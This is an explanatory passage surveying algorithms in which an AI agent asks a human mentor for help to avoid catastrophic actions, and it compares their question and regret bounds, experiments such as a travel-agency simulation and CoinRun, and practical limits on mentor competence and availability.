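Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks its mentor approaches zero, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. They give no limit on how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two safe actions and one earns twice as much reward, the agent learns to prefer the better one.

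*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. The agent asks only when its likely models of the demonstrator disagree. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose a robot is imitating its owner, and one model gives a 70% chance that the owner lifts a cup and a 30% chance that the owner slides it, while another gives 50% to each. The robot lifts the cup with 50% probability, slides it with 30% and asks with the remaining 20%.

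The test was a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, who leave for good once the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. The agent started with about half a million possible models of the person making the recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. That is 1.5% of steps, but a client wanted a recommendation on only three eighths of them, so the agent asked on roughly 4% of its decisions. The starting models included the correct one, which would be hard to ensure with a real person.

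Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by its beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still under consideration implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor act instead. For example, suppose a robot wants to lift a hot pan, but one hypothesis implies that its owner never would. The robot lets her act, and if she lifts the pan, it discards that hypothesis.

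For an agent that plans over roughly $H$ steps, the number of handovers grows as $H^{1/4}$ and the regret as $H^{3/4}$. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can outperform an advisor who is safe but mediocre.

| Method | What the agent starts with | What the mentor must be like | Questions | Long-run standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | A class of policies and a measure of similarity | Follows one fixed policy from the class | Share falls to zero at a known rate | The mentor |
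| Cohen and Hutter | Possible worlds and mentors, including the true ones | Any policy on the list | Probability falls to zero, with no known rate | At least the mentor |
| Cohen and colleagues | Possible demonstrators, including the true one | Any policy on the list | Probability falls to zero | The demonstrator |
| Kosoy | A finite list of worlds and advisors | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Number grows as $H^{1/4}$ | The best policy |

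### Can the agent tell what is unfamiliar?

The algorithms that use similarity need correct distances, but not $L$ or the full description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues compare having those distances to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

An experiment with a video game shows how detection can fail. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents in CoinRun, a platform game where the goal is to reach a coin. An agent that has always found the coin at the end of the level may learn to run to the end and ignore a coin that lies elsewhere. Letting the agents ask a supervisor for help consistently improved their performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake.

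The internal state apparently did not represent the coin, so a level with a moved coin would count as familiar under any distance calculated from that state. In CoinRun the agent just misses a coin, but a surgical robot has to ask before its first mistake because the harm could be permanent.

Bayesian agents don't rely on distances, but the truth must be among the hypotheses they consider. A very broad set of hypotheses makes this plausible but requires a calculation that nobody can carry out. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models and offer it as an ideal to approximate.

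The 2024 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has a similar problem with its list of candidate policies. In the million-step example above, a class with a VC dimension of 1 could need up to 410,000 candidates, and one with a VC dimension of 5 could need about $10^{28}$.

### Is the mentor competent and available?

An agent that matches its mentor also makes the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it avoids catastrophe for 10,000 steps only 37% of the time, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

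Their mentor also always gives the same answer in the same situation, which real people often don't do. The Bayesian methods allow for a mentor who acts partly at random, as long as the agent's list includes that pattern of behaviour. None of these methods lets the mentor say "I don't know".

Asking a mentor to act has an advantage over asking a person to watch for danger, as overseers did in the Atari human-intervention study. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry it out by accident.

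All the guarantees assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A robot holding a cup can usually wait a minute for its owner to answer, but a car approaching a junction cannot. If mentors are slow, the agent needs a safe way to wait, such as stopping the car, and the proofs do not include one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and suggest that agents could also learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic.

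Even a few questions can burden a mentor if they are scattered. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues in which the agent starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The mentor gives more answers in total but is interrupted less often. The method was tested on tasks that restart after a failure, so the experiments do not show how well it prevents failures that cannot be undone.

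### How large the bounds are

The guarantees weaken quickly as situations become more complicated. The table uses the 2025 rate of Plaut and colleagues, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, leaving out constants and other factors.

| Numbers describing a situation ($n$) | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps in the task before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
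| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

If two numbers describe each situation, the mentor would answer about 100,000 questions in a million steps, which would take almost 1,700 hours at one minute per question. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers. A good description might reduce them to a few dozen, but that would still be far too many for the bound to guarantee much independence from the mentor.

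The limit on lost reward shrinks at the same rate but includes a factor of $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million steps. When one number describes each situation, this factor raises the limit from 3% of the maximum reward to 44%. With two numbers, the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

Kosoy's bounds do not depend on $n$, but they grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who acts optimally at least a tenth of the time, the regret bound is no lower than the worst possible regret until the agent plans over about $10^{14}$ steps, even if the bound's unknown constant is only 1.

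These are worst-case limits, and an agent may need far fewer questions in an ordinary environment, as the travel agency simulation suggests. The similarity-based method has slow rates partly because the agent must cover the whole range of situations with the mentor's answers, one question at a time. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a stored set of the mentor's past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, but they haven't yet worked out by how much.
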